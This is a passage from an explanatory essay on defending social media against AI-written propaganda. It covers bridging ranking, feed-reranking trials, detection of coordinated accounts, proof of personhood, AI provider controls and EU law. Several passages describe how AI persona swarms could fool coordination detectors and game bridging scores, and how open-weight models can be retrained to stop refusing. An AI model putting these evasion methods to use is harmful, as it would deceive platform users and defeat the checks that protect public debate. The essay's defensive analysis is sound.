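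*Two Fault Lines* (2026) recounts how Ovadya and Thorburn later generalised the idea to ranking. Bridging rewards agreement between opposed camps, so a false claim that both camps believe would score well. Fake accounts could also vote like members of opposed camps and then all approve the same post. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists X's defences, which include looking for groups of raters who act together. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI swarms could manufacture a consensus that seems to cross political divides, which a bridging score would reward.

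### Trials on real feeds

Piccardi and colleagues tested a narrower change in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 American users of X. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed and sent it to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. It flagged posts with at least four of these features, about a tenth of the average feed.

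After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down some people's feeds for a week, which cut their exposure to these posts by 91 percent. In a parallel experiment, it added flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23 percent. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. People with fewer flagged posts also reported less anger and sadness while using X, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

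The preprint found no significant effect on engagement, but the version later published in *Science* did, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*. People shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, although they reacted slightly more often to the posts they saw. In an exploratory analysis in the preprint, flagged posts got no more engagement than milder political posts. This is evidence against the idea that hostile wording always does better under engagement ranking, though the analysis compared different posts, not variants of the same message.

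Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe a larger and longer trial in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. From September 2024 to February 2025, they randomly assigned 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers.

| Alternative feed | What it changed | Effect on affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
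|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the parties | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
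| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |

Together, the five feeds reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. All five estimated effects were in the same direction, but the study was too small to show which feed worked best. Diverse Approval, the closest of the five to ranking by approval across groups, had no clear effect. It relied on a language model's prediction of what each party would like, so the result is weak evidence about a system that uses real votes.

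The effect on engagement varied by platform. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The researchers say in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that they don't know why. People also reported slightly worse experiences, especially with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. News knowledge and support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

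Hiding hostile posts entirely may cost platforms more. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on the sites and saw fewer ads, which gives companies a financial reason to keep such posts.

### Would authors simply adapt?

These trials changed only the participants' feeds, so writers had no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect a permanent change to have larger effects, because politicians and journalists would write more constructively to reach people. Writers could also learn to imitate whatever the new score rewards.

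*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) analyses this choice with a mathematical model in which creators can get engagement by improving their content or by using tricks such as misleading headlines. Ranking by engagement gets the most engagement from a fixed set of posts, but once creators respond to the ranking, it can produce less engagement than ranking by quality would. Even a platform that cares only about engagement might therefore do better with another target. The result assumes that the platform can measure quality, which is hard in practice.

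How easily a new target can be gamed depends on how the platform measures it. If software scores posts for compassion and reasoning, an author with access to similar software can test a thousand drafts without showing any to readers. The highest-scoring draft might be "I really want to understand both sides, but as a mum I'm frightened for the school." It makes the same appeal to fear as the original but sounds more thoughtful. If the score depends on votes from opposed camps, the author needs real readers in both camps, or convincing fake ones, to find out what works, so a shortage of feedback again limits automated testing.

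Some adaptation would improve the posts. If supporters of the incinerator approve only of posts with accurate figures, authors who want their approval have a reason to check the figures.

### Finding accounts that act together

Platforms can also reduce the reach of fake accounts, whatever those accounts post. To find them, platforms can look for activity so similar that independent people are unlikely to have produced it. Suppose two accounts each share 20 links, chosen at random from 10,000. The chance that they have at least five links in common is less than one in a billion. Real people don't choose links at random, and many will share the same popular story, so platforms have to allow for some overlap. They can also compare when accounts post, how they word their posts, and which accounts they promote.

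Meta says that it removes influence networks for their behaviour, whatever views they promote, and that this still works when the networks use generative AI. A model can vary the text, but the operators still have to register accounts, connect to the internet and pay for ads. One Russian network targeting Hungary kept Pages dormant for months, then renamed them all at the same time just before its campaign, a pattern that better-written posts would not have hidden.

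Meta's August 2026 report shows that networks using AI can still be detected, but it can't show what share of networks escape detection. Meta doesn't expect its advantage over attackers to last indefinitely.

Schroeder and colleagues expect AI personas to defeat detectors that rely on synchrony. Each persona can have its own slang, photographs and posting schedule, and operators could train a swarm to imitate the patterns of a real protest movement. This prediction mainly concerns similarities in what accounts post and when. It is compatible with Meta's experience because Meta can also see technical traces. An outside researcher who sees only public posts would lose more of their ability to detect coordination.

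Making detectors of coordinated accounts more sensitive would also flag more genuine campaigners. A hundred parents who copy the same text about an incinerator from a group chat may look more coordinated than a hundred carefully varied fake accounts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing detectors on simulated swarms and auditing them publicly. Simulations can only reveal weaknesses against tactics their designers thought of.

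### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Another approach is to require proof that a person is behind each account. In one design, a trusted organisation verifies a person once and issues them a cryptographic credential. The platform can then confirm that the holder is a real person with no other account, without learning their name. This would limit how many votes or replies one operator could fake, and so protect bridging scores as well as feeds.

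Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity among the most promising measures but list serious drawbacks. Millions of people online have no identity documents, and biometric checks, such as face or iris scans, create privacy risks. Rules that require real names endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Criminals can also hijack verified accounts, and owners could rent them out or let a model write their posts. The researchers therefore favour letting verified people post anonymously and rechecking them periodically.

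Another proposal is a symbolic subscription fee. At $1 a month, 10,000 accounts would cost $120,000 a year, compared with about $1,000 for a single round of phone verifications on X. The fee would deter small commercial operators more than states, and it would exclude some people who can't easily pay online.

### Stopping models from writing the variants

AI companies can train models to refuse harmful requests, filter prompts and outputs, and ban customers. Refusing individual requests works poorly for political text, because ten versions of a leaflet look the same whether a parents' group or a covert operation asked for them. Patterns across many requests, such as one customer asking for hundreds of comments in the voices of invented residents, are more revealing.

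Companies can also combine what they know. Meta found the network behind the fictitious International Burke Institute after reviewing information from OpenAI.

These controls are much weaker for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company can't ban someone who runs a model privately, and that person can leave out the filters or retrain the model to stop refusing. The small models in Olejnik's propaganda experiment never refused in the first place. Enforcement by providers may therefore push careful operators towards downloadable models. The quality of their short posts may drop little, since such posts have room for only a claim or two.

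### Making the response harder to use

Operators can select among message variants only if they can tell which ones work. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms stop paying for content spread by malicious swarms and discount fake engagement when they rank posts or share revenue. These changes would weaken networks that use automated comments to gain reach. Platforms have a reason not to make them, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that help sell advertising, so the researchers also want platforms to publish audited figures for bot traffic.

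Platforms could also give advertisers and automated accounts less precise data. Suppose an operator shows two posts 43,000 times each, and their true click-through rates are 1.0 and 1.2 percent. With exact click counts, the better post has the higher count more than 99 percent of the time. If the platform adds random noise with a standard deviation of 100 clicks to each count, that falls to about 72 percent. The noise would barely affect the results of an advertiser with a hundred times as many showings, so the measure would mostly hinder small testers. The platform's own software could also still use the exact counts to choose among ads.

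A platform that blocks automated data collection to hinder propagandists can also block research, because researchers are often small testers too. Milli and colleagues collected tweets through Twitter's data service and a browser extension, and researchers in the reranking trials intercepted feeds without the platforms' help. Special access for approved researchers would help, but if the platform chooses whom to approve, it can keep out its critics.

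### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, including manipulation through fake or automated accounts. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, which can include changing how they rank content. They must also give approved researchers access to data and offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

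Offering another feed probably has little effect by itself. Most people keep the default, and switching the ranking off did not change political attitudes in the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X. The duty to reduce risks could have more effect, but regulators have to show that a particular ranking creates a risk and that the company's response was inadequate.

The European Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for misleading blue ticks, a deficient ad archive, and obstacles to researchers' access to data. These breaches affect how easily outsiders can detect manipulation, but the fine did not concern how X ranks posts. In January 2026 the Commission extended its separate investigation of X to cover the recommender system.

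The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that substantially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A misleading post about the incinerator would rarely meet all these conditions, because most political messages have small effects that are hard to trace to any one voter. The ban would apply more clearly to a chatbot that learned to manipulate vulnerable users, and the Act separately bans harmful exploitation of people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Neither law makes it easy to punish an anonymous operator abroad who runs a downloaded model.

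### Who decides what to demote?

Piccardi's team chose to lower posts in the feed rather than remove them, partly because lowered posts remain available. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that removing posts might raise "censorship concerns". But a post loses most of its audience if few people scroll far enough to see it, so demotion only partly addresses those concerns.

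The choice of features is also political. Opposing bipartisan cooperation is a legitimate position, yet it was one of the three features that predicted colder feelings towards the other party in Piccardi's exploratory analysis. The study flagged only posts with at least four features, which protects many ordinary arguments, but a platform or government could lower that threshold.

Bridging has a related drawback. A true and important claim may at first persuade only one side, and campaigners for unpopular causes often have to offend people before they win them over. If the incinerator really would harm children, a ranking that rewards broad approval might keep most people from seeing the warning. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it. Engagement ranking also suppresses some speech, including calm posts that few people react to, so keeping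 it isn't neutral either.

Government intervention also carries risks. Schroeder and colleagues warn that officials could use badly designed rules to punish selected platforms, and that politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading content. They are most wary of state-backed AI agents that answer propaganda with their own messages, because a government could use the same agents to suppress dissent. They would allow such agents only with independent oversight, public criteria and clear labels. They also prefer policing coordination to policing content, so that officials don't have to decide what is true. But someone must still distinguish fake movements from real ones, and a government facing protests has an incentive to call them fake.

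Users could make some ranking choices themselves. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) reports that Piccardi's team has released its code for others to build on. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building open-source software that would let people on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, choose or create their own ranked feeds. Letting users choose avoids imposing one view of good speech on everyone. However, people who enjoy hostile posts may never switch, which would leave authors with an audience to provoke.
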